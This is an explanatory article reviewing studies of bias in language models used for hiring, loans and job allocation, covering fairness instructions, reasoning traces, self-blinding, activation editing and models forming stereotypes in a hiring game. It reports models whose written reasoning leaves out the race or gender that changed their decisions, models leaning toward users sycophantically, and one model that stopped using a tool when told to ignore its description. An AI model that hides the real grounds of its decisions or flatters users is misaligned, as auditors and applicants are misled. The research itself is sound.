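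The same overshooting occurred outside race and gender. Christian and Mazor gave the models 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates over washing up, and varied which party was the user. GPT-4.1 leaned towards the user by 9.34 logits. When told not to be sycophantic, it leaned against the user by 5.94 logits. The instruction seems to have moved the model in roughly the right direction without giving it the information it needed to correct by the right amount, much like the overacting in the human games.

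One possible cause is that naming a thing makes it more prominent. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found that telling models not to mention a concept made it more accessible, especially when long or related text followed. They traced part of the effect to components in the middle of the network that amplified the forbidden word after earlier layers had suppressed it. They didn't test decisions about people, but a similar process could explain why telling a recommender to disregard gender led it to recommend more news about women to a user referred to as "her".

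GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are no longer current, and newer models may have less bias to suppress. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released up to April 2026 on applications for about 6,000 real job advertisements, changing only the applicants' names. GPT-3.5 favoured white candidates by 2.1 percentage points. Nearly all the later models either favoured Black candidates by under 2 points or had no detectable gap, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or gender. But the prompts were short and contained no text about company culture, the kind of addition that brought back large gaps in the Meta experiment.

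The one relevant test of whether newer models are better at ignoring what they have been told is not encouraging. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), the wording of a tool's description affected how aversive models reported a task to be. When instructed to treat that wording as cosmetic, models from the Gemini and Grok families showed about the same effect as before, and Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool.

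### Reasoning that leaves the group out

If a model can't ignore a candidate's race or gender, a recruiter could still discard the affected decisions, provided the model's written reasoning revealed the influence. Karvonen and Marks checked whether it did, using Claude Sonnet 4 with its built-in reasoning in the version of the Meta experiment with 20 interviews on offer. They picked out 63 résumés for which the decision changed with the name and pronouns, and the reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

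One of these résumés belonged to a military IT specialist with an engineering degree and about 20 years of experience. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model listed her strengths, noted the government background and untidy format, and concluded that her experience made her worth interviewing "despite some format issues". When the name was Todd Baker, it listed almost the same strengths and the same two concerns, but rejected him because the format and the lack of experience at a modern technology company might keep him out of the top tier. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, and the problem is visible only when the two are compared, but a recruiter would normally see just one.

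Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence of race or gender to report. But chance wouldn't produce the consistent advantage that Black and female candidates had in this version, so the reasoning must have left out something that affected many of the decisions.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, repeated the check on the same résumé data with seven models and an automated method. One language model proposed features of an application that might affect the decision, and the researchers created versions of the application with each feature strengthened or removed. When a decision changed, another model checked whether the reasoning had cited the feature. A bias counted as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

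Five models gave women an advantage without mentioning it, and five did so for candidates with Black-sounding names. These advantages were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points. In loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

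Grok 4.1 Fast was the exception. For one feature related to race, its reasoning mentioned the subject in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It noted, for instance, that an applicant called Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority. In university admissions it sometimes counted this in the applicant's favour, while in loan decisions it called it irrelevant. This openness makes a bias easier to catch, but Grok was still biased, and its reasoning left some racial effects in hiring unmentioned. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, left as many biases unmentioned in loan decisions as a comparable model without that training.

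Other tests also found only a loose connection between reasoning and decision. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was below 0.6 in most cases. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) classified more than 27,000 pieces of reasoning about questions involving gender and found some that were logically correct but still ended in a biased answer. A mention of race in the reasoning is therefore a useful warning, but its absence is very weak evidence that race played no part, and a paired test is a much better check.

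### Professed fairness and actual choices

Asking a model directly about its attitudes is no more reliable. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) tested GPT-4o on 12 combinations of a situation, such as a flood warning, with gender, race or political views. In the direct version, they told the model what somebody had done, such as evacuating, and asked which group the person most likely belonged to, with "unknown" as an option. GPT-4o showed a significant bias in one of the 12. In the other version, the model wrote descriptions of 100 people from each group and then chose what each person would do. The choices differed significantly between groups in 11 of the 12. When officials advised against joining a protest, 99 of the 100 Asian characters stayed away, while every Black character joined.

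The contrast was sharper in newer models. GPT-3 showed bias on all 12 direct questions but in only two of the simulations, partly because it made nearly everyone in them act the same way.

These simulations are quite different from hiring because the model was playing people, not judging them. The prompt that produced each character also included a question about how likely that person would be to evacuate, which invites stereotyping. When Li and colleagues left out the written descriptions, the differences by gender and race in the flood case disappeared. But the experiment does show that a model can learn to answer "unknown" to an obvious question about groups while group still affects its other responses, so an employer can't establish that a model is fair by asking it such questions.

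### Asking a copy that was never told

The alternative is to remove the information. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sent a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model that had no access to the conversation, and returned the copy's answer. A model could remove the race and gender from a case, send it to the copy and use the copy's decision. Christian and Mazor call this self-blinding.

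Without a fairness instruction, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 3% of responses and Qwen almost never did. Telling the models to ignore race and gender raised the rates to 24% for GPT-4.1 and 30% for Qwen, while asking what they would have decided without knowing them raised the rates to 35% and 8%. "Do not discriminate" had almost no effect, perhaps because it doesn't suggest hiding anything.

The models also made mistakes when redacting. Under the "ignore" instruction, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but it left in "he" or "she" in 33% of its calls, and Qwen did so in 78%. Sometimes a model sent the facts without the question, as if the copy had access to the earlier conversation.

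Christian and Mazor therefore prepared correct redactions themselves and tested whether the models would accept the copy's answer. The final chance of a "yes" has two parts:

chance of "yes" = (chance the copy says "yes" × chance the model agrees) + (chance the copy says "no" × chance the model says "yes" anyway)

Suppose the copy says "yes" 60% of the time, the model follows a "yes" 95% of the time, and it overrides a "no" 10% of the time. The model then answers "yes" 61% of the time (0.57 + 0.04), very close to the blinded answer. Both real models mostly deferred to the copy. Under all three instructions, their answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, and no race or gender had a significant advantage.

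However, the model that knows the group still makes the final decision. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic. That may go too far, since the influence that an instruction fails to remove could also produce a difference of this size. But unlike silent reasoning, the override leaves a record that lets an auditor see what the model sent to its copy, what the copy answered and whether the model followed that answer.

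An employer with a structured application form can simply delete the applicant's group from the form before the model sees it, then use the model's answer. Self-blinding requires at least one extra call to the model for every decision, and it makes more sense when the information is scattered through a conversation and somebody has to judge what to remove.

### Editing the model's internal representation

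Karvonen and Marks removed the information at a later point, inside the model. As a network processes text, each layer turns every fragment of the text into a long list of numbers called an activation. Related ideas often correspond to a direction in these numbers, so the activations for résumés with Black-sounding names lie, on average, further along one direction than those for résumés with white-sounding names.

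The researchers found the race direction by running each model on the short invented cases from Tamkin and colleagues. At every layer, they averaged the activations for each racial group, took the difference and rescaled it, so that numbers that naturally vary a lot wouldn't dominate. They also calculated the midpoint between the two groups. Then, while the model was reading real résumés, they moved every activation to that midpoint:

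new activation = old activation − (position along the race direction − midpoint) × race direction

If Black-coded text averages +4 along the race direction and white-coded text averages −2, the midpoint is +1. The correction moves an activation to +1 whether it started at +3.5 or −2.5. It leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so the model keeps its information about skills and experience. The same correction was made for gender.

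In the four open models tested, this correction reduced gaps of up to about 12 percentage points to less than 1 point in most settings and less than 2.5 points in all. It was derived from invented cases a paragraph long, but it also worked on full résumés with company text. An earlier attempt by other researchers on two smaller models removed only about half the bias and transferred poorly to new prompts, so the success may depend on the model or the method.

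The edit reduced accuracy slightly for two of the models and noticeably for one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

The edit also changed how many candidates got interviews. In the simple setting, the rate changed by at most 1.8 points. With the Meta text, Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67%, and Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias. But Gemma 3 12B had a race gap of about 10 points, and closing it by moving both groups to a rate between their old ones would shift the overall average by at most about 5 points. Even if the gender gap were equally large, closing both would explain only about 10 points of the 13.5-point rise. As with the instructions, a model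 can treat groups more equally while also becoming more lenient towards all of them.

Most employers couldn't use this method because it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that rent GPT, Claude or Gemini don't have. The published version also covers only race (Black and white) and gender (male and female). Someone would have to think to include caste, religion or disability, and each would need its own direction.

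### Clues that survive redaction

Deleting a name doesn't necessarily hide a person's group. In the experiment that used alumni groups instead of names, the models favoured graduates of the historically Black universities. The internal edit shrank this gap too, even though the researchers had derived the edit from cases that never involved colleges. This is good evidence that the models were responding at least partly to race, not only to the colleges' prestige or location. Internal editing also has an advantage over redaction here, because it can act on a group that the model has inferred.

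*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés in Singapore. The researchers wrote 100 résumés without names and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or white men or women. All 18 models could identify ethnicity and gender from these additions almost perfectly. They inferred ethnicity from languages, and gender from activities and hobbies.

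The models also treated the versions differently, ranking Chinese men highest most often and generally placing Malay and Indian candidates last. A brief explanation before each decision slightly widened the average gap between groups, but the effect was not consistent across models. The clues were deliberately stereotyped (mosque volunteering, building computers, baking), so real résumés would usually reveal less. Some of the clues could also be relevant to the job. But in a follow-up, only the listed languages differed, and none of the advertisements required a particular language. The Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested.

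The wording of a résumé can affect a model's salary estimate. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. The estimates were 1% to 2.8% higher on average for the male versions. For 300 of the résumés, they then varied the description separately from the name, title and pronouns. Stereotypically male wording, such as "decisive" and "technical lead", led to higher estimates than stereotypically female wording, such as "empathetic" and "people manager", in every model tested, even when the name stayed the same. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for only about a third to three fifths of the gap, so removing them would not close it.

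The rest may not be bias. A technical lead and a people manager do different jobs, and an employer might pay them differently whatever their gender. But if men and women describe the same experience in different words, a model that rewards the men's wording will give them higher salaries. A redactor would have to decide which differences are relevant to the job and which only indicate gender, and stricter redaction would delete more of the candidate's record.

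### Decisions that need the group

Sometimes a model should be told which group a person belongs to. It can't make allowances for a hijab or a disability if the system has hidden that information. Wang, Phan and colleagues wrote questions to test whether models draw such distinctions, and the models often answered as if every group were the same.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* suggests that those failures may occur because a model applies the easier rule of treating everyone identically instead of working out whether a difference matters, even though it may be able to detect that difference. If so, a better prompt or better training might recover the right answer. Deleting the group from the prompt would make recovery impossible, because the model would have no difference to detect.

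Self-blinding is more flexible in principle, since the full model could send its copy information about a disability that affects the work and leave out the applicant's race when it doesn't. Christian and Mazor suggest training models to make such choices but haven't tested it. Blinding also prevents a model from deliberately allocating jobs evenly. If its input omits applicants' villages, it can't detect that all its engineers have come from Upton.

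## How a model forms a bias from its own results

The biases about race and gender in the earlier tests came from training. A model can also form a new bias from the results of its own decisions, even about groups that an experimenter has made up. Psychologists first showed this effect in people, and researchers later adapted their test for language models.

### How people sort invented groups

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, ran two online experiments with 2,404 adults. Participants visited a fictional place, Toma City, where four groups lived. In each of 40 rounds, a participant picked someone from one group to help with a small business, and earned a point worth one cent only if that person helped. At the end, participants estimated how often each group would help and rated its warmth and competence. Even when all four groups were equally likely to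 help, participants who chose their own helpers favoured some groups and came to believe that the groups differed.

This doesn't require prejudice or a poor memory. Bai et al. got the same result from a simulated player using Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm for choosing between options of unknown value. The player starts with no opinion, expects each group to help half the time, and updates that figure after each round:

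expected success rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (successes + failures + 2)

One success with the Tufa raises their estimated success rate to 67%, and a second raises it to 75%. Before each choice, the player randomly draws a plausible success rate for every group, based on the results so far, and picks the group with the highest draw. An untried group can still be picked, but this becomes less likely as the favourite's record improves. After *n* successes and no failures with one group, and no tries with the others, the chance of picking that group next is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 4). That is 25% at the start, 40% after one success, 50% after two and 79% after ten. A failure on the first try would have cut it to 10%.

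In the simulation, every group helped 90% of the time, so the first group chosen usually helped and its lead over the others grew. The player eventually estimated its favourite group accurately but greatly underestimated groups it had hardly tried. It lost nothing by neglecting those groups, because they were no better than the favourite.

That explains why one group might become a favourite, but not why people associate different groups with different kinds of work. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025) turned the game into a hiring task with 20 real jobs and gave it to 1,310 people. For each vacancy, participants recommended one of the four groups to the mayor of Toma City, and they earned money for good recommendations. Again, every candidate had the same high chance of success.

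Participants generalized from one job to similar ones. Someone who had done well with a Reku custodian would recommend Rekus as cashiers and dishwashers too, without having seen a Reku do either job. One participant put mostly Aimas in jobs like doctor, Tufas in jobs like lawyer, Wekis in childcare and similar work, and Rekus in jobs like janitor. Afterwards, this participant rated the Aimas as trustworthy and competent and the Rekus as neither. This pattern was unusually clear, and participants varied a lot.

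A comparison group watched the mayor make random choices. The hires they saw were more evenly spread, but random choice almost guaranteed that. The ratings are better evidence. People who had made their own choices saw bigger differences between the applicant groups in trustworthiness and competence, and they also sorted imaginary future applicants more unevenly.

In a second experiment, with 807 people, Bai and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to explore more. They paid a bonus for variety, lowered everyone's chance of success, or made two of the groups unavailable in most rounds. Each change led people to spread their hires more evenly, and the effect was at least two-thirds as large as the original difference between choosing and watching. That supports the idea that too little exploration causes the sorting. The participants in both experiments were online workers, though,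 and people who hire for a living might behave differently.

### The hiring game for language models

Wu and colleagues gave the hiring task to language models as a conversation. The opening message tells the model that it is a hiring consultant in Toma City, whose residents come from four ancestral villages, and lists the 20 jobs. The jobs fall into four groups of five, based on how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Doctors and teachers rate high on both, lawyers and bankers on competence only, and childcare aides and waiters on warmth only. Janitors and cashiers rate low on both.

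In each round, the model sees one vacancy and four new applicants, one from each village, with no other information about them. It names a village and learns whether the hire succeeded. The model doesn't know that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job. The researchers tested 16 models, most of them with both direct prompting and chain of thought, and ran the 40-round game 30 times for each combination of model and prompting method.

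A run might begin with a vacancy for a doctor. The model has no earlier results to use and recommends the Aima, who succeeds. The second vacancy is for a janitor, and the model tries the Tufa, who also succeeds. The third is for a professor. That job resembles a doctor's, so the model recommends the Aima again and earns another point. In the fourth round it recommends the Reku as a lawyer, and the Reku fails. When a banker's job comes up, it tries the Weki, who succeeds.

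The conversation now records two good Aimas in professional jobs, a good Tufa janitor, a good Weki banker and a bad Reku lawyer. As similar vacancies come up, the model keeps hiring from the village whose workers did well in that kind of job. The Reku lawyer had only a one-in-ten chance of failing, but if the model never hires another, it will never get evidence that the failure was bad luck.

The list of past results is part of the prompt, so it doesn't change the model's weights. A new conversation starts without that list, and the model may form a different bias. An employer would therefore see this effect only in a system that keeps a record of how its earlier choices turned out, such as an AI agent with a memory.

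Forty rounds are also far too few to find out which village suits which job. Each class has about ten vacancies, enough for two or three hires from each village. A researcher would normally want about 200 hires from each village to distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one.

### The stratification index

Wu and colleagues scored each run mainly by its stratification index. The index uses entropy, a measure of how spread out something is. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a village's hires that went to the four job classes, then:

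entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

stratification index = 2 − average entropy of the four villages

A class with no hires adds nothing to the sum. If a village's hires are spread evenly across the four classes, each share is ¼ and each term is ¼ × 2 = ½, so the entropy is 2 and the index is 0. If half the hires are in one class and half in another, those two terms are ½ each, so the entropy is 1 and the index is 1. If all the hires are in one class, the entropy is 0 and the index is 2.

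The right baseline for a 40-round game is about 0.25, not zero, because a model that picked villages at random would still score that much. Each village gets only about ten hires in a run, and chance rarely spreads ten hires evenly over four classes. A split of 5, 2, 2 and 1, for instance, is ordinary and scores 0.24. A standard approximation for this effect, 3 ÷ (2 × hires per village × ln 2), gives 0.22 for ten hires and 0.02 for a hundred.

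The index doesn't account for how many hires each village gets, so a village with a single hire scores 2, whatever the job. Suppose a model gave 37 of the 40 posts to Tufas, spread over all four classes, and one post to each of the other villages. Its index would be about 1.5, even though it hadn't matched villages to kinds of work. A high score can therefore mean that a model has nearly shut some villages out, rather than given each village its own kind of job.

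Wu and colleagues used two other measures. Between-group divergence compares the villages with one another. It is 0 if they all have the same mix of jobs and 1 if no two villages share any class of job. The other compares the same village across runs. It is low if, say, the Tufas always end up as janitors, and high if they are janitors in one run and doctors in the next.

### Models sorted the villages more than people did

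The table shows the main results, each with an example of how one village's hires could be split among the four classes to give roughly that index.

| Who chose | Stratification index | Between-group divergence | Example of a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.29 | 50%, 20%, 20%, 10% |
| People | 0.84 | 0.56 | 70%, 20%, 10%, 0% |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 | 0.69 | 85%, 15%, 0%, 0% |
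| o3 | 1.83 | 0.80 | 97.5%, 2.5%, 0%, 0% |

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, scored 1.41. Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 1.79 with direct prompting. Qwen 2.5 72B with chain of thought scored lowest of the leading models, at 0.89, not statistically distinguishable from the human score. Chain of thought lowered the index for most of the leading models, but often by too little to rule out chance.

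These figures come from the November 2025 version of the paper. Wu and colleagues presented a revised version at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in July 2026, and coverage of it gives the same scores for people and o3. The abstract in ICML's *Oral 3C LLM Social Impact & Interpretability* also repeats the finding that newer and larger models sort more. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) counts 15 models in the conference version, one fewer than in the earlier version.

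The trend with newer and larger models appeared in every family that Wu and colleagues compared. With direct prompting, Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku. Haiku's index was therefore about 0.22 or below, which means its choices were no more sorted than random ones. Newer models usually do better than older ones on the standard question sets for social bias, so a developer who relied on those tests would see steady improvement and miss this problem.

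Haiku's low score probably doesn't mean that it was fairer, because a model that ignored its results, or couldn't use them, would also spread its hires about as evenly as chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models "draw more precise inferences about past outcomes", and so favour a village whose earlier hires did well in similar jobs. That fits the trend, but "precise" is too strong, because two successful Aima doctors are almost no evidence that Aimas make better doctors than Wekis. The newer models are better at noticing a pattern in the results, but apparently not at judging whether it could be due to chance.

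### Did the bias form during the game?

Wu and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the biases formed during the game. Otherwise, the models might have had a preference from the start, perhaps because "Weki" sounds like a name for a janitor, or because some of them may have been trained on text about the human experiments, since the names have been in print since 2022.

A village's jobs changed from run to run. The measure of this change averaged 0.52 for the leading models, slightly above the 0.47 for people. The researchers also ran a test without any history. They gave each of ten combinations of model and prompt a single vacancy, and repeated this 20 times for each of the 20 jobs. When they pooled each combination's 400 choices, the stratification index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, below the 0.25 for random choice.

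This evidence is good for some models and weaker for others. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an index of only 0.04 in the test without history, and its villages changed jobs a lot between runs (0.60). Claude Sonnet 4 with chain of thought had similar values, 0.08 and 0.61. These two models' preferences must have come largely from what happened in each run.

Claude Sonnet 4 with direct prompting, by contrast, tended to give the same villages the same jobs from run to run. It came close to confining each village to one class of job. If chance had decided which class, a village's class would have differed between runs about three times out of four, and the measure of change between runs would have been around 0.7 instead of the observed 0.30. The figure for o3, which sorted just as strictly, was 0.48, so its villages also tended to end up in the same jobs. The human figure of 0.47 isn't a fair comparison,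 because people sorted the villages less strictly, which leaves less room for change between runs.

The 0.25 baseline is also too high for the test without history, because that test pooled 400 choices rather than 40. With about 100 hires per village, random choice would score around 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 with direct prompting, and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.19. Hiring very rarely from some villages inflates the index and could explain part of the excess, but avoiding those villages would itself be a different kind of starting preference.

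The layout of the prompt may give the model a starting preference. The prompt lists the four villages, and then the jobs in four lines, one per class, always in the same order. A model could pair the first village with the first line, the second with the second, and so on. Shuffling both lists in every run would test this. The two highest scores in the experiment therefore probably reflect both a bias formed during the game and a starting preference that early successes confirmed.

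### Is the game a fair test?

The prompt gives the model a reason to sort people by village. It includes the statement that "jobs may require different kinds of skills", rewards good matches, and gives no information about the applicants except where they come from. A model that looked for differences between the villages was making a reasonable guess about what the user wanted. Without using the village, it could only have chosen at random. The game is therefore poor evidence of what a model would do with real résumés, and Wu and colleagues found that relevant details such as education usually reduced the sorting.

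However, the human participants faced nearly the same task and sorted the villages much less. The prompt may explain why any sorting happened, but it doesn't easily explain why the models sorted more than people did. Memory might account for some of the difference, since a person has to remember what happened 20 rounds ago, while a model is given the full record at every decision.

Feedback is also much faster and clearer than in real hiring. A real employer may wait a year to find out whether an accountant was a good choice, and the result will depend partly on the accountant's manager and colleagues. A bias like this would therefore form more slowly there, but it could still form, because the employer would learn only about the people it hired.

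How much a model sorts people by group also depends on the scenario. When Wu and colleagues asked models to place refugees from four small ethnic groups in Canadian cities, with no information except ethnicity, Claude Sonnet 4 sorted people *less* than the other models did. An employer choosing a supplier therefore can't treat a model's score in Toma City as a fixed trait.

The sorting does not harm the model's results in the hiring game, because it can expect 36 successes in 40 rounds whichever villages it hires from. But models also commit too early when one option is better. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) gave models 50 rounds in which to delegate work to one of two other agents, and agent A was better than agent B. A sensible player would try both and then mostly use A, as a standard algorithm with an exploration bonus did. The language models typically settled on one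 agent within the first few rounds and stayed with it, so that across 30 runs they chose A either nearly every time or almost never. In many runs they kept using the worse agent.

### Newer models and stricter controls

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, October 2026) shows that experiments with invented groups are sensitive to small choices in the design. In this study, the models themselves belonged to the groups. Eight copies of a model formed two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each copy divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then gave each copy a series of separate decisions that differed in one detail, such as whether it could see the group names or the record of the earlier rounds.

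When the models were giving away points that they couldn't keep, the group name alone produced a large bias. GPT-4.1 mini gave about 6 points more to its own group than to the other, and the record of earlier rounds added almost nothing. When Chen added an option to the prompt that let the models keep points for themselves, the effect of the name fell to about 2 points and the record added nearly 4, so the record now appeared to be the larger cause of the bias.

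The effect of experience persisted under this control in most models. It also extended to strangers who shared the group name but had not taken part in the earlier rounds, much as participants in the human hiring task generalised from one Reku custodian to other Rekus. When Chen replaced the real record with a scripted one in which everyone shared equally, the favouritism almost disappeared. When the script showed a model's own group favouring the other side, the model also favoured the other side. This happened in all 15 OpenAI models tested, which is strong evidence that the models were copying the behaviour in the record.

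The table gives results for some of the models when they could keep points. Each figure is the number of extra points, out of ten, that went to the model's own group.

| Model | Effect of the group name alone | Added by the record of earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
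| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The influence of experience grew from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Luna, similar to the trend in the hiring game. But it disappeared in GPT-6 Astra, which split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did much the same. So newer models don't always have more of this bias, and a trend found in models up to 2025 may not hold for current ones.

The prompt's wording also mattered, especially for weaker models. When Chen rewrote it in plain prose, the effect of the record on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to zero. Nine stronger models showed a clear effect under all four wordings Chen tried. The baseline scores in the hiring game come from one wording, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general finding that the leading models sort the villages far more than chance would.

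Astra's even splits don't show that it would treat the villages of Toma City evenly. Its copies had shared equally from the first round, so their record contained no favouritism to imitate. When Chen gave Astra a scripted record in which each group favoured its own members, it responded strongly. The hiring game also has no equivalent of a five-five split, because the model has to pick one applicant in every round, and luck will make some choices look better than others. To spread its hires evenly, the model would have to rotate between villages on purpose or ignore the results. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the hiring game on Astra, Opus 5.5 or any other model from late 2026, so we don't know whether they would do either.

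## Why the goal of successful choices outweighs fairness

Every applicant in Toma City has a 90% chance of success, so hiring fairly doesn't lower a model's expected score. The expected total is 36 successes in 40 rounds whichever villages the model hires from, and chance typically moves it by about two points either way.

The models mostly kept sorting the villages when Wu and colleagues asked for fairness. The researchers tried adding "Try to be fair in your decisions" to the prompt, describing the model as an assistant that values equality and fairness, and describing the city as one that values diversity. Each statement helped in some cases, but none did so reliably. The villages are equally good, so fairness and success don't actually conflict. But the models don't have this information, and after a few results they can wrongly estimate that hiring evenly would make their choices less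 successful.

### What a few results do to the estimates

A hypothetical chooser starts undecided about every village and keeps a separate record for each class of job. It estimates a village's success rate as (successes + 1) ÷ (hires + 2), the formula used in the simulations of human choices.

| A village's record in one class of job | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| No hires | 1/2 |
| One success | 2/3 |
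| One failure | 1/3 |
| One success, one failure | 1/2 |
| Two successes | 3/4 |
| Nine successes | 10/11 |

Suppose the chooser always picks the village with the highest estimate. When the first doctor's job comes up, all four villages have an estimate of 1/2, so it picks one at random, say the Aimas. The Aima succeeds nine times out of ten. After a success, the Aimas' estimate rises to 2/3 while the others stay at 1/2, so the next doctor is an Aima too.

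Later failures rarely change this, because the Aimas' estimate stays above 1/2 as long as their successes outnumber their failures. If the chooser stays with the first village in a tie, the chance that it ever switches is one in nine, and almost all of that comes from the 10% chance that the first hire fails.

By these estimates, hiring a doctor from another village after one success seems to lose 1/6 of a point (2/3 − 1/2). The apparent loss rises to 1/4 after two successes and about 0.41 after nine. The real loss is zero throughout, but the chooser can't find that out without hiring from the other villages. An instruction to be fair, given once at the start, therefore competes with an apparent loss that grows as the favourite's record improves.

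The same rule that locked in a favourite when most hires succeeded spreads the jobs around when only 10% succeed. The first Aima doctor probably fails, which lowers the Aimas' estimated success rate to 1/3, below the 1/2 of the three untried villages. The chooser tries the Tufas, who probably fail too, and then the Rekus and the Wekis. Once all four have failed, they are level at 1/3. Another failure lowers the Aimas to 1/4, so the chooser moves on again. An occasional success only delays this, because it returns a village with one failure to 1/2, and two more failures bring it back down to 1/3, level with the rest.

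This is a simplified model of the behaviour. Nobody has shown that language models carry out this calculation, and the model's chooser is greedier than the simulated player in the human research, which sometimes picked an untried group. But the model predicts roughly the right size of effect. If each class of job stayed with a randomly chosen first village, the stratification index, excluding villages with no hires, would average about 1.5. The leading language models averaged 1.39.

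The simplified chooser doesn't explain o3's score of 1.83, which requires nearly every village to have a class of job to itself. If the first choices were random, that would happen in only about 9% of runs. It also doesn't explain why a model described in Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* stopped hiring a group as doctors after one failure and gave its members jobs as janitors instead. For the simplified chooser, a doctor's failure isn't evidence about how well the group would do as janitors. The models seem to have added an assumption that each village must be suited to something, perhaps because they were told in the prompt that jobs may require different skills.

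Always hiring from the village with the highest estimate is also a poor way to pursue success when the villages might differ. Hiring once from another village seems to give up 1/6 of a point, but if that village turned out to be better, the chooser could gain from it at every later vacancy. Early in the game, a chooser that cared about its total score would have a selfish reason to spread its hires. The goal that outweighs fairness is therefore mainly to score the next point, rather than to raise the total.

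### Lower success rates

Wu and colleagues varied the hiring game in several ways, which lets us test this account. Most of these experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 72B. Tech Brew lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest models in the study but gives no scores for them, so the figures below may not hold for newer models.

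The most direct test cut every applicant's chance of success from 90% to 10%. The simplified chooser would then keep moving between villages, and the models did spread their hires more evenly, especially when they reasoned first. But only GPT-4o with direct prompting and Claude Sonnet 4 with chain of thought scored below the 0.25 expected from random choice.

Llama 4 Maverick fitted this account only with chain of thought, when its index was 0.31, close to random. With direct prompting its index was 1.23, well above the human score of 0.84 in the ordinary game, even though about nine in ten of its hires failed. A model that followed its results would not keep choosing villages whose hires had mostly failed. Llama might have been repeating names that appeared often in the record, whatever the outcome, or it might have had a starting preference. Its direct answers in the test without history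 were slightly more sorted than chance would explain, but that preference looks too weak to produce an index of 1.23.

Having 90% of both doctors and dishwashers fail is not very realistic, so Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what percentage of the population could succeed at each job and used its answers as the success rates. The rates ranged from 6% to 87%, lowest for jobs like doctor and highest for jobs like janitor. Within each job, all the villages still had the same chance of success.

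GPT-4o's index was 0.82 with direct prompting and 0.60 with chain of thought. Both scores were lower than in the ordinary game but much higher than random choice would give. The account predicts a result in between, because the chooser should rotate between villages for the hard jobs and settle on a favourite for the easy ones. A stricter test would score the hard and easy jobs separately and check whether the janitors were more sorted than the doctors.

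If that is right, the risk of a spurious favourite depends partly on how often an employer's hires work out. When most of them do, as most employers would want, a model is less likely to try other kinds of candidates.

### More randomness

If models stick too closely to a favourite, making their answers more random might seem an easy remedy. Software that runs a language model has a setting called temperature, which controls how closely it follows the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1 it uses them as they are. A higher temperature makes them more even:

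new probability of an option = p^(1/T) ÷ the sum of p^(1/T) over all the options

Here p is the original probability and T is the temperature. Suppose a model gives the Aimas a 97% chance and each of the other villages 1%. At a temperature of 1.5, the Aimas' chance falls to about 88%. If their chance had started at 99.9%, it would fall only to about 98.6%.

Wu and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5 for four models with direct prompting. They left out Claude Sonnet 4 because its maximum temperature is 1. The index did not fall detectably for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick. It fell for Qwen 2.5 72B, but only to 0.91, and the evidence for that drop is weak (p = 0.04) because, with four models tested, chance alone would produce at least one p-value this low about one time in seven.

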